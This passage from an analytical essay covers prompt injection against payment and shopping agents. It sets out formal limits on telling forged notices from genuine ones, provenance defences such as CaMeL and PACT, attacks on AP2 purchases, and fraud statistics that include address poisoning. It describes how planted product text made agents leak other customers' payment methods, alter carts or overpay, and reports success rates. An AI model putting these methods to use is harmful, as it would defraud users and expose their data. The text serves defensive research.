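Given the theorem, a low attack rate also means little without the matching approval rate for genuine notices. Codex's reviewer, Guardian, approved only 2 of 33 attacker payments in the delegated rent test described earlier. If genuine notices had produced the same inputs, Guardian would have approved only about 6% of genuine payments as well.

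### Extending the bound to requests the user typed

Fei and colleagues state their bound for records written by a genuine source or an attacker. The same proof seems to cover restated requests, but this is an inference, not one of their results.

Let I(t) be the probability that the authorizer receives input t from an informed user, and D(t) the probability that it receives t from a deceived one. If it accepts a share i of informed requests and a share d of deceived ones, then

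i − d ≤ TV(I, D)

The proof still holds when t contains no document, because it requires only that the acceptance decision depend on t and on nothing else that differs between the two groups. When both users send the same message with the same surrounding data, the distance is zero, and the result reduces to the earlier argument that an authorizer can't use a valid signature to tell them apart. The inequality also sets a limit in the more realistic case where deceived users write somewhat differently. If they mention deadlines more often, for example, an authorizer can use that, but only as far as the distance allows.

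Retyping probably makes the authorizer's job harder. The letter may have had an odd tone or a badly copied logo, but neither appears in "pay the rent to account X". The data-processing inequality implies that if the forgery affects what the tenant does only through the letter, the tenant's responses to forged and genuine letters can't be easier to tell apart than the letters themselves. Those responses include sending nothing, so the inequality doesn't apply exactly when we consider only the tenants who make a request.

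What the bound requires for any improvement is evidence that differs between the two cases. Suppose the authorizer receives an extra item e, and that for any given text t, e has the same probability R(e | t) whether the notice is genuine or forged. The new distance is

½ Σ |G(t)R(e | t) − F(t)R(e | t)| = ½ Σ |G(t) − F(t)|

since the probabilities R(e | t) add up to 1 for each t. The distance hasn't changed, so the best possible check hasn't improved. A valid signature on the tenant's request is evidence of this kind. So are the tags that Fei and colleagues attach to user messages, and they prove that their bound still holds for a value the user left to a document.

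Payment history shows that most tenants are paying an account they have paid before, so the authorizer can concentrate on changes. But it doesn't distinguish a genuine change from a forged one, because X is new to the tenant whether the landlord has changed banks or a thief has written the letter.

A record of who owns X could help separate genuine notices from forged ones, even if they read identically. If a search of the record showed a mismatch for 5% of the accounts in genuine notices and 80% of those in forged ones, rejecting the mismatches would let through 95% of genuine notices but only 20% of forgeries.

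Writing "verified sender: landlord" at the top of the notice would not have this effect, because a forger can write it too. *The Envelope Layer* (2026), a study of labels that tell an agent where a message came from, makes this point. In its tests under a strong label, the share of attacks that Claude failed to refuse rose from 13% to 52% when the attacker forged a realistic message envelope, even though the system prompt had declared all incoming content untrusted.

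### What tracking each value can do

Some defences record where every value the agent handles came from. In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), one model turns the user's request into a short program before any model reads the letter. A separate model then reads the letter, but it can only return a value such as an account number. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains that the interpreter running the program labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

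Under this design, a malicious letter can't add a second payment or raise the transfer limit, because the program contains no such step. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that keeping the two models apart doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting the value itself, which is why CaMeL adds labels and policies. The paper also notes that the approach can't handle tasks in which untrusted data specifies the actions. A program written beforehand can pay the account named in the letter, for example, but may not be able to make whatever change the letter asks for.

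PACT applies a more specific rule to each argument of a tool call. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email their boss a summary of a web page. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. PACT therefore gives every argument a role and a minimum level of trust. The levels, from highest to lowest, are trusted constants, the user's words, tool output and external content. A value made from several sources gets the lowest of their levels. Email text may come from external content, but recipients and bank accounts must come from sources at least as trusted as the user's words.

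Under this rule, PACT blocks an account taken from a notice, whoever wrote the notice. If the tenant types the same number, PACT finds an exact match in the tenant's message, gives the number the user's level of trust and allows the payment. The same would happen if the tenant pasted the whole letter. For the rent request, the published rules imply these outcomes:

| Defence | Account left to a genuine notice | Account left to a forged notice | Account typed by the tenant |
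|---|---|---|---|
| AuthGraph | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| CaMeL, with a policy that accepts the notice as a source | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| CaMeL, with a policy that accepts only the user | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| PACT's basic rule | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

All the designs in the table treat genuine and forged notices alike, as expected from the bound, but they differ in which error they make. A tenant can avoid the stricter rules by retyping the number.

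Blocking both kinds of notice reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Fan and colleagues ran PACT on AgentDojo with five models. With the three strongest, PACT stopped every attack, and the agents completed 38–46% of their tasks, compared with 29–31% under CaMeL and 46–60% with no defence. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. In Li and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn, CaMeL let no attacks succeed but completed no tasks, because its fixed programs couldn't adapt to what the agent found.

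Tracking is still useful when the user delegates. It can require the account number to come from the landlord's letter, so that an attacker has to forge or alter that particular letter. It can also let the letter set only the account number and leave the amount to the tenant, which would have limited the damage in the earlier example of a forged notice that changed both the payee and the rent. And it keeps a record of the number's origin through later steps. When Fan and colleagues disabled PACT's tracking across steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks it stopped fell from 100% to 80%, because an untrusted value could pass through another tool and lose the record of its origin.

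Most importantly, tracking shows where the software begins to rely on the letter. Garby and colleagues' programming language has an explicit "endorse" instruction for raising the trust in a value, so a reviewer can find every place where a program does this. With a delegating request, unlike a restated one, the program has to accept the number, and it can be written to require a justification first. PACT's most precise level allows for this by letting a trusted procedure issue a certificate that permits a particular value to fill a particular role while keeping the record of its origin. The certificate is only as reliable as the procedure's checks, and what those should be is a separate question.

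These benefits depend on accurate labels. Fan and colleagues' software automatically assigned roles and origins for 20 real tools, and got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the origins right. In another test, they deliberately labelled every recipient or destination as ordinary content, and the share of attacks that were stopped fell to 40%.

### Whether agents will always face this problem

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) begins a broader argument with an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay only if the approval is real. An agent that ignores such claims will refuse legitimate refunds, and one that accepts them will pay some fraudulent ones.

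They generalise this using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms concern who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. An attacker can tell a lie about any of these that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

Their proof uses two situations in which the agent observes the same things, but paying is right in one and wrong in the other. The agent pays with the same probability p in both, so the chance of paying the attacker plus the chance of refusing the legitimate request is p + (1 − p) = 1. At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. This matches Fei and colleagues' bound when the distance is zero. For other distances, that bound implies that the two error rates add up to at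 least 1 − TV, or 0.90 in the example above.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish that such a pair of situations exists for every agent. If a trusted verifier reported whether the approval was real, the agent's observations would differ between the two situations and the theorem would no longer apply. The "always" in the title rests on a further, informal claim that attackers can invent unlimited contexts while each verification method covers only some of them.

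In their most striking experiment, an attacking model rewrote emails to make an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply that its user hadn't authorised. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. The attacking model most often quoted a forged earlier message from the user. Authentication could fix this problem, because software that recorded what the user had really written could expose the forgery.

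In another experiment, which comes closer to delegation, researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, that clause falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to act. When the user had asked only for a summary, sending a reply counted as an error. When the user had told the assistant to handle such emails, a reply counted as correct even if the email contained the false claim. Like Wang and colleagues, they treated the user's delegation as enough to make a reply correct, although their refund example shows why it may not be.

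The informal claim about unlimited contexts seems too pessimistic for payments like the rent. A forger can attribute the new account to a merger, a frozen account or a change of letting agent, and an agent that tried to verify every such story would never finish. But the forger uses all of these stories to make the tenant believe that X belongs to the landlord. Reliably checking whether it does would defeat them all, though it wouldn't help if a dishonest landlord sent a letter demanding rent that the tenant doesn't owe.

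## Signed purchases whose choice was steered

People who shop through an agent often name a kind of product and let the agent choose one after reading sellers' descriptions. A seller can lie in a description to influence that choice. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a good test of how far signatures help, because it uses signed records, called mandates, of what the user allowed and what the agent bought in each purchase.

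Google announced AP2 in September 2025. The specification on the protocol's website, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, dates from April 2026. Work to standardise the protocol now continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its login standards.

### One purchase under AP2

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a pair of women's shoes that cost $199. In this sample, the user leaves the agent to complete the purchase alone:

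1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which set limits for a purchase it hasn't yet made. One allows a single pair of these shoes from one named shop. The other allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop. Both expire after an hour.
2. A trusted surface, such as a wallet app, shows the limits to the user, who approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The app then signs both mandates with the user's key. AP2 doesn't allow this component to rely on a language model.
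3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout that states the product and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key, one for the checkout and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, so an attacker can't reuse them for a different cart.
5. The credential provider, often a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a payment token.
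6. The shop checks the cart against the limits, its payment processor takes the money, and both return signed receipts.

If the user stays to finish the purchase, no open mandates are needed. The trusted surface shows the final cart, and the user signs the closed mandates directly. In either mode, the company that provides the agent may sign for the user once the user consents.

Older documents and much of the research refer to intent, cart and payment mandates. These correspond roughly to the records in version 0.2:

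| Older name | Record in version 0.2 | Who signs | What the signature fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | Open checkout and payment mandates | The user | Limits on products, shops, payees and amounts |
| Cart mandate | The shop's checkout | The shop | Products, prices and total |
| Cart mandate | Closed checkout mandate | The user, or the agent if the user is away | Approval of that one checkout |
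| Payment mandate | Closed payment mandate | The user, or the agent if the user is away | Payee, amount and card for the same checkout |

### What the limits cap

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 therefore tries to limit the damage a misled agent can do. According to the page, these limits keep the worst financial result "strictly bounded" even if the agent chooses badly.

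In the shoe example, the user has approved one product from one shop for at most $200, so a dishonest seller has almost nothing left to influence. But someone who asks for "running shoes under $200" leaves the agent a wide choice, and a seller can influence that choice as long as the price stays below $200. The agent also drafts the limits it asks the user to approve, so if it has already read a dishonest product description, those limits may reflect the seller's wishes.

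AP2's designers started with card payments and plan to add real-time bank transfers, which could include rent. But the limits wouldn't protect the deceived tenant, because the tenant would approve X as a permitted payee.

### Three attacks through product descriptions

Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, showed that planted text could influence an AP2 shopping agent's choice of product and expose other customers' data, even with the mandates in place. They ran only ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, extended this work to a larger set of attacks and tested a defence.

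Louck and colleagues assume that the user, the shopping agent and the credential provider are honest. The attacker is a merchant with a verified identity who can write anything in its product descriptions, but can't change the user's request, the wallet, the model or the agent's own instructions. They ran the attacks against AP2's unmodified sample software, using fictional customers and cards:

- **Vault Whisper** tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. It succeeded in 90% of 50 trials.
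- **Branded Whisper** tells the agent to alter the cart, for example by adding a product, raising a price or redirecting the payment. It succeeded in 56% of 50 trials.
- **Selection Whisper** gives no instructions. It makes a false claim about the products, and the agent concludes from this claim that it should recommend a more expensive one. It succeeded in 73.3% of 90 trials.

These percentages come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper figures are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the small Google model specified in AP2's sample agents. The Selection Whisper figure is for that model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the older model, Selection Whisper succeeded in only 23.3% of trials.

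The researchers also improved the wording over several rounds. Vault Whisper rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and Branded Whisper from 14% to 34% to 56%, with no change to the model. The results therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve against a susceptible agent, not how often merchants do this.

### A false claim about stock

Suppose a user asks for running shoes under $200, and a shop lists one suitable pair at $120 and another at $160. The merchant states in the $160 pair's description that it replaces the $120 pair, which the merchant says has been discontinued, although both are in stock. The agent reads the claim, reasons sensibly from it and puts the $160 pair in the cart.

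Every record of this purchase is consistent. The user asked for running shoes and got them. The cart contains a product the shop displayed, at the displayed price, and the payment matches the cart. The only thing wrong is the agent's reason for preferring one pair to the other, which none of the mandates record. The user overpaid by $40, well within the limit, so AP2's claim about bounded losses still holds. But a merchant with thousands of customers would still find it worthwhile to take an extra $40 from each.

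Louck and colleagues tried Selection Whisper on 17 Google models, and it succeeded in 23.3–73.3% of trials. Larger models were no safer, with rates of 61.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.1% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. An early test recorded a rate of zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro because a length limit cut off its answers before it named a product. The attack succeeded in 41.1% of trials on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

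Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in only 1.2% of trials. It declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, suggested a different product or asked the merchant whether the cheaper one was available. Asking the merchant helps only if the merchant answers honestly. As with forged notices, a low success rate doesn't prove good judgement, since a model that disbelieved every claim about stock would do just as well. Still, the result shows that a model can check such a claim before acting on it.

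The problem also occurs outside AP2. In tests on two unrelated agent systems, the agent chose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials on one and 29 of 30 on the other when one sentence was added. Without that sentence, neither agent ever chose it.

False facts also seem harder for models to resist than commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a planted instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but accepted a false factual claim in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so this comparison is rough, but it fits the earlier finding that models summarising a conversation flagged planted commands far more often than plain account numbers.

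The claim's effect also depended on how it reached the assistant. When researchers pasted the most effective sentence into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, it recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When the assistant read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve. Sehwag and colleagues found the reverse with OpenAI's o3, which followed planted commands more often when they arrived in the user's answer. The two studies used different models and kinds of text, so neither route seems reliably safer.

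### Why A-VIP blocks two attacks but asks about the other

Louck and colleagues' defence, A-VIP, checks whether each step of the purchase stays within what the user authorised. It mostly ignores the wording of product descriptions.

The defence against Vault Whisper removes the agent's ability to name a customer. The agent supplies only a session number, and the credential provider uses the login to determine whose payment methods to use. It then issues a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant. Planted text can't get the agent to request someone else's card, because the request has no field for a name. The researchers acknowledge that a simpler check that the account belongs to the logged-in customer would also stop the leak, but this check wouldn't prevent someone from reusing a token elsewhere.

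Against Branded Whisper, A-VIP keeps a copy of each product's identifier, price and currency as the shop displayed them. It rejects any cart with a product the shop didn't display, a changed price or a total that doesn't add up. The quantity can't exceed what the user requested, and the money must go to the merchant that displayed the product. These checks caught all seven kinds of altered cart, with no false alarms.

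The same checks accepted all 68 carts that resulted from successful Selection Whispers on two models. This was correct, because an honest shop would produce the same cart, with the $160 shoes at $160, for someone who wanted those shoes. A stricter comparison between cart and listing would make no difference, since the two already agree. To reject the cart, A-VIP would need to check whether the $120 pair was really out of stock, and the signed records don't contain enough information to do that.

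A-VIP therefore falls back on price. If the user hasn't set a budget, it asks for confirmation whenever the cart contains something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. Under this rule, it asked for confirmation for all 68 carts and for all 16 honest purchases in which the more expensive product was the right choice and the user had given no budget. It didn't ask for confirmation for eight similar purchases with a budget.

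Louck and colleagues argue that a budget removes unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. This seems true only when the budget is tight. The user in the shoe example set a $200 limit, so the rule as described would accept the $160 pair without asking. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would also miss a product promoted at the lowest price, or an unwanted accessory sold as part of a single product.

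When applied to results from 27 models, AP2's list of permitted payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and its price ceiling stopped all 534 inflated prices. A tight ceiling also stopped all 567 switches to a more expensive product, but a generous one would have let them through.

AP2's sample agent for users who are present sets no such limits, which Louck and colleagues treat as a gap. The criticism is a little harsh, because the limits in the specification are meant mainly for users who leave the agent to complete the purchase alone. A user who is present sees the final cart, and AP2 relies on them to notice anything wrong with it.

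### Valid mandates with an attacker's terms

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, list 48 threats to AP2 and sort them into five families. Four of these concern such matters as stolen keys, fake software, replayed mandates and missing audit records. The remaining family, which they call semantic manipulation, contains ten threats in which a mandate has a valid signature but doesn't match what the user intended. They describe three ways for this to happen:

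- In context poisoning, an attacker influences what the agent reads before it drafts the mandate. Selection Whisper fits here.
- In tool-path abuse, an attacker interferes with the agent's tools, for example by changing the values it passes to them.
- In mandate-content divergence, the mismatch is in the mandate itself. The agent may fill in a missing limit without asking, or the screen may show the user something different from what they sign.

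No complete public deployment of AP2 existed at the time, so the researchers built their own and demonstrated attacks on it. One attack is closer to the rent case than anything in the Whisper study, because the attacker deceives the user as well as the agent.

A user asks the agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 and plans to let it complete the purchase unattended. A dishonest merchant writes in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be decided at checkout. Part of the agent is supposed to compare the draft mandates with the user's request and raise an alarm if they differ. But since a recent software update, it has accepted differences that the circumstances seem to justify, so it raises no alarm. The trusted surface then presents the $80 ceiling and the missing payee restriction as room for adjustment at checkout. The user sees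 no warning, believes the merchant's explanation and approves, and the merchant charges $80 for the $50 camera.

This is a manipulated request. The user authorised up to $80, but only because the merchant lied. In the legal terms used earlier, it is fraud in the inducement, because the user could see the ceiling and was wrong only about the reason for it. Aviv and colleagues note that if the screen had shown only the $50 price, the failure would instead have been mandate-content divergence. That would be closer to Edith's holiday cards, since the user wouldn't have known what they were signing.

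The proposed remedy is to let a merchant's text report prices but never justify a higher limit. The trusted surface should display the exact maximum, flag any missing payee restriction and reject any maximum above the limit the user originally set. That last check works because the user said "$50" before the merchant could deceive them. In the restated rent request, however, the forged letter came first, so the only account number the tenant gives the agent is the attacker's.

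### When the user approves the steered cart

In the Whisper tests, the attacker misleads the agent, and the honest user doesn't know. Someone who asks for running shoes under $200 would have asked for the same thing without the dishonest merchant, so the attacker hasn't manipulated the request. These tests show that a properly signed purchase can rest on a corrupted decision, but they don't measure how often users are deceived. Louck and colleagues had no human participants, and the user in the camera demonstration believes the merchant because the scenario was written that way.

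If the user then approves the cart, they are making a new request, for a particular pair of shoes at $160, and this request can be manipulated even though the original was not. Suppose the agent explains that the $120 pair has been discontinued and that it has chosen the replacement, and the user believes this and approves. The approval is genuine, reaches the shop unaltered and concerns the user's own money. But the user gave it because of the merchant's lie, and would have refused if they had known that the cheaper pair was in stock. This meets all five conditions of the rent case, with the agent passing on the deception in good faith.

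If the agent shows only the $160 pair and gives no explanation, the user may still approve because they trust the agent to have found a good match. The merchant's lie has then influenced the user's belief without the user seeing it, a pattern that *Are You Sure?* calls agent-mediated deception. But a user who sees both pairs and prefers the colour of the more expensive one has made an ordinary choice, and would probably have bought it without the lie.

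The usefulness of a confirmation question therefore depends on the information it contains. "This costs $40 more than another pair that matches your request" gives the user a reason to look again. "The $120 pair has been discontinued; shall I buy its replacement for $160?" repeats the lie, and many people would reasonably say yes. A-VIP flagged all 68 steered carts, so it would have asked 68 questions, but nobody tested how people would have answered them.

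### What the records prove afterwards

Approval also changes what the user can say in a dispute. If the agent bought the shoes on its own, the user signed only the limits and can truthfully say they never saw this pair. If the user approved the final cart, their signature covers the shoes and the price. AP2 treats the verified mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw, but leaves handling disputes to others.

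Mastercard's Verifiable Intent standard serves a similar purpose. Louck and colleagues describe it as proof, produced after a transaction, of what the user authorised. It supports disputes but doesn't prevent the purchase. Such proof would help a user whose agent had spent $250 against a $200 limit, but for the $160 shoes it would mostly help the merchant, because that purchase was within the limit. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has also published a draft framework that would let the companies involved see what a consumer had authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

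A buyer may be able to have a contract set aside if the seller lied, as the merchant did here and the bank in Mrs Philipp's case did not. But the user needs evidence of what the merchant claimed. The sample checkout in AP2's documentation contains the product's name, its price and the shop's policies, but no description, and the copy of the listing that A-VIP keeps also omits the description. The merchant may have deleted the sentence about the discontinued shoes by the time of the dispute.

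Aviv and colleagues recommend tying the mandates to the relevant material that the agent used before anyone signed. If the shop had signed a hash of its product description, and the agent had kept the text, the user could later prove what the shop had claimed. The purchase would still go through, but lying would be riskier for the shop. Someone who sends a tenant a forged letter signs nothing under a verified identity, so the same kind of record would show only what the letter said, not who wrote it.

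## How often people authorise what a deceiver wants

Bank fraud statistics count payments that customers were tricked into authorising separately from payments that a thief ordered, so they give some idea of how often people approve a payment because someone lied to them.

### What strong authentication can't stop

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives the fullest European count. Payment firms in the European Economic Area reported €4.2 billion of fraud in 2024, 17% more than in 2023. Bank transfers made up €2.5 billion of this. Fraudsters manipulated customers into authorising more than half of that sum, which is roughly €1.25 billion or more.

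According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), manipulation of the payer was the dominant type of transfer fraud in nearly every reporting country in the region. In central bank figures cited in Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026), manipulation accounted for 59% of fraudulent transfers in Cyprus, while 97% of fraudulent card payments were unauthorised.

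European law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which means that the customer must give two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint. The EBA and ECB's figures for 2024 suggest which frauds this reduces:

| | Card payments | Bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €1.3 billion, up 4% | €2.5 billion, up 24% |
| Fraud as a share of all payments by value | 0.033% | 0.001% |
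| Who gave the fraudulent order | Usually the fraudster, often with stolen card details | The deceived customer, for more than half of the value |
| Fraud rate with strong authentication | Lower than without it | Higher than without it |
| Customers' share of the losses | 38% | About 85% |

The EBA and ECB think fraud rates are higher for strongly authenticated transfers probably because banks apply the check more often to large or risky ones. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether the check helps. The evidence for cards is better but has a similar weakness. Card fraud rates were about seventeen times higher when the other party was outside the region, where the law may not require the check. However, thieves may also prefer to spend stolen card details there.

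How deception gets past strong authentication is clearer than how often it does. A second proof of identity stops someone who has only a stolen card number, but a deceived customer can supply both proofs. In its press release on the figures, the EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, but that the growing manipulation of payers needs new countermeasures.

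### Authorised fraud in the UK

UK Finance, the British banking trade body, says in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that its members recorded 3.8 million cases of unauthorised fraud in 2025, with losses of £703 million, and 248,070 cases of authorised push payment fraud, with losses of £576 million. Authorised fraud made up 6% of cases but 45% of losses, up from 35% of losses in 2020. The average loss per case was about £2,300 for authorised fraud and about £180 for unauthorised fraud. Unauthorised losses fell by 5% during the year, while authorised losses rose by 19%.

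Even these figures leave out some deceived people. Criminals often trick a customer into revealing a one-time passcode, then use it to add the customer's card to a digital wallet. The thief gives the payment order, so the loss counts as unauthorised even though deception made it possible.

The rise in authorised losses seems to conflict with the evaluation for the Payment Systems Regulator, which found that the regulator's scam policies had reduced fraud losses in their first year. UK Finance counts more kinds of payment, including transfers abroad and payments by large businesses, but this explains only part of the difference, because its figures also show that losses from personal accounts rose by £102 million in 2025 and losses through Faster Payments rose by £77 million. Timing may explain more of the difference. The evaluation covers a different twelve months, and UK Finance records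 a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, which can be years after the payment if the victim thought it was an investment.

UK Finance distinguishes the two kinds of deception described earlier as "malicious redirection", which deceives people about who will receive the money, and "malicious payee" fraud, which deceives them about what the payment is for, such as a fake investment. Redirection has fallen from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter. Losses to malicious payees rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. An agent that could reliably tell who owned an account would therefore address the smaller and shrinking part of the problem.

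An agent also wouldn't see most of these deceptions. UK Finance reports that 66% of cases began online and 17% by phone or text message. Only 1% began with an email, though those cases accounted for 7% of losses. The figures rely on what victims remember, but they suggest that searching the user's mailbox for forged notices would miss most scams.

### Invoice and mandate scams

The forged rent letter would count as an invoice or mandate scam, in which a criminal gets someone who owes a real payment to send it to the wrong account. Typical cases involve a criminal who poses as a builder, solicitor or supplier and announces new bank details, often after breaking into an email account. UK Finance's figures for 2025 were:

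| | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,088 | 1,217 |
| Losses | £13.3 million | £28.0 million |
| Average loss | About £12,200 | About £23,000 |
| Share of losses returned | 71% | 38% |

These scams, the closest match to the rent example, are fairly rare but expensive for their victims. They made up less than 1% of authorised fraud cases but 7% of losses. Since 2020, cases have halved from 4,721 to 2,305 and total losses have fallen from £68.8 million to £41.3 million, although losses from personal accounts rose by 24% in 2025.

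UK Finance counts only confirmed cases in which someone lost money, so the figures leave out forged letters that tenants throw away and payments that banks stop. A fall in cases therefore doesn't establish that people have learned to spot forged notices. Cases could also fall because criminals send fewer letters or banks catch more payments. UK Finance suggests that payee-name checks and warnings during a payment help prevent redirection. If an agent fills in the payment form, the tenant may never see those warnings, and some of the improvement could be lost.

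Otherwise the evidence carries over to restated requests fairly directly. The victim believes the false account details and authorises the payment, whether they type the details into a banking app or give them to an agent. Open banking, in which customers let another company's software start a payment from their bank account, is a step closer to using an agent. Banks told Open Banking (2026), the body responsible for the UK's standards for such payments, that social engineering remained the main cause of fraud. This feedback was anecdotal, but it suggests that adding a software intermediary hasn't made deception a less important cause of fraud.

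### Lookalike addresses in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency provides something bank statistics lack, which is a public record of failed attempts. On Ethereum and similar networks, a payment address is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits. Hardly anyone remembers one, and wallet apps often display only the first and last few digits, so people copy addresses from their recent transactions. Address poisoning exploits this habit:

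1. The attacker watches the public ledger for a payment from the victim to some recipient.
2. The attacker generates random keys until one produces an address that begins and ends like the recipient's.
3. The attacker makes a transaction that places this lookalike in the victim's history.
4. The victim later copies the lookalike, signs a payment to it and can't reverse the payment.

Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, describe three ways to carry out the third step. The attacker can send the victim a tiny sum from the lookalike address. They can create a worthless token with a familiar name and record a transfer of it from the victim to the lookalike, for the same amount as the real payment. Or they can record a transfer of zero tokens from the victim to the lookalike, which many token programs let anyone do. With either of the last two methods, the victim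 appears to have paid the lookalike before.

Matching *k* digits takes about 16ᵏ attempts on average, so three digits need about 4,000 attempts and ten need about a trillion. Attackers have matched ten. In May 2024, someone sent 0.05 ether to an address they intended to use, possibly as a test. The payment alerted an attacker, who within minutes had planted an address with the same first four and last six digits. About an hour later, the victim sent the lookalike address 1,155 wrapped bitcoin, a token that tracks bitcoin's price, worth about $70 million.

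Dau, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, describe this theft and provide a later count. The two studies overlap, so their totals can't be added together:

| | Tsuchiya and colleagues | Dau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2022 to June 2024 | November 2022 to May 2025 |
| Networks | Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain | Ethereum |
| Poisoning attempts | 270 million | 56 million |
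| Payments to attackers | 6,633 | 4,209 |
| Losses | At least $83.8 million | About $166 million |
| Attempts per successful theft | About 41,000 | About 13,000 |

Tsuchiya and colleagues looked for attacks that followed payments in the main dollar-linked tokens. Dau and colleagues also covered ether and a list of 100 tokens, which helps to explain the higher losses they found. The $70 million theft accounts for 42% of their total.

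Attackers can profit from such low success rates because attempts are so cheap. Tsuchiya and colleagues put the cost of one poisoning transfer at about a dollar on Ethereum and a cent on Binance Smart Chain. Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* gives Ethereum's share of the 2022–2024 figures as roughly 17 million attempts and $79.3 million stolen. The average attempt therefore stole about $4.70 on Ethereum and just under two cents on Binance Smart Chain, more than the transaction fee in both cases.

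Lower fees have since made the attack more common. Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade in December 2025 cut transaction costs about sixfold. According to Protos' *Ethereum address poisoning spike, ‘wallets aren’t ready’ says researcher*, a researcher named Sergeenkov compared the 73 days before and after the upgrade and found that attempts rose from 30,000 to 167,000 a day and losses from $4.9 million to $63.3 million. Successful thefts rose only 2.6-fold, so each attempt was less than half as likely to work. As a rough indication of the volume, Coin Metrics' *Ethereum’s Post Fusaka Activity Surge* reports that transfers of less than a dollar rose from about 20% of activity in the two main dollar tokens to over 70% at the peak.

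One success in 41,000 attempts doesn't show that people are hard to fool, because most targets probably never looked at the planted entry or had no reason to pay that recipient again. Neither study measures the useful rate, which is the share of people who copy the wrong address when they are about to pay and have both addresses in front of them.

In every successful theft, the owner of the money still validly signs the transaction, but would have refused if they had known whose address it was. Unlike the tenant, who knows that account X is new and has a false explanation for it, the cryptocurrency victim doesn't realise that the address is new. A warning that they have never paid this account before might save the cryptocurrency victim, but would give the tenant no new information.

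An agent would probably do better than a person at some of this, since a program can easily compare all 40 digits of an address. But if a user says "send it to the address I paid last week", the planted record of a payment could mislead the agent. Checking a new request against payment history, as an agent could do with the tenant's old account, works only if attackers can't write to that history. Banks are safer in this respect because a stranger might send the tenant a penny but can't ordinarily add a payment in the tenant's name.

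### People misled by their own agents

*Are You Sure?* reports an experiment on agent-mediated deception with 303 participants recruited online. Each completed three of nine realistic tasks with the help of an AI agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour a job applicant. In another, a travel agent inflated a competitor's price to promote a preferred seller. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

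The participants saw one of three warnings about the risks of AI. The study also compared people with advanced technical expertise with everyone else:

| Warning | All who noticed | Technical professionals | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

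The study's headline figure of 8.6% applies only to people who saw the weakest warning, and the overall figure was 14.1%. Just 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

The paper's numbers are not entirely consistent. It gives the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also counts 85 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. The lower percentages may be rates per task, since each person did three tasks, but the paper doesn't explain this. The finding that most people missed most attacks seems reliable, but the exact rates are less certain.

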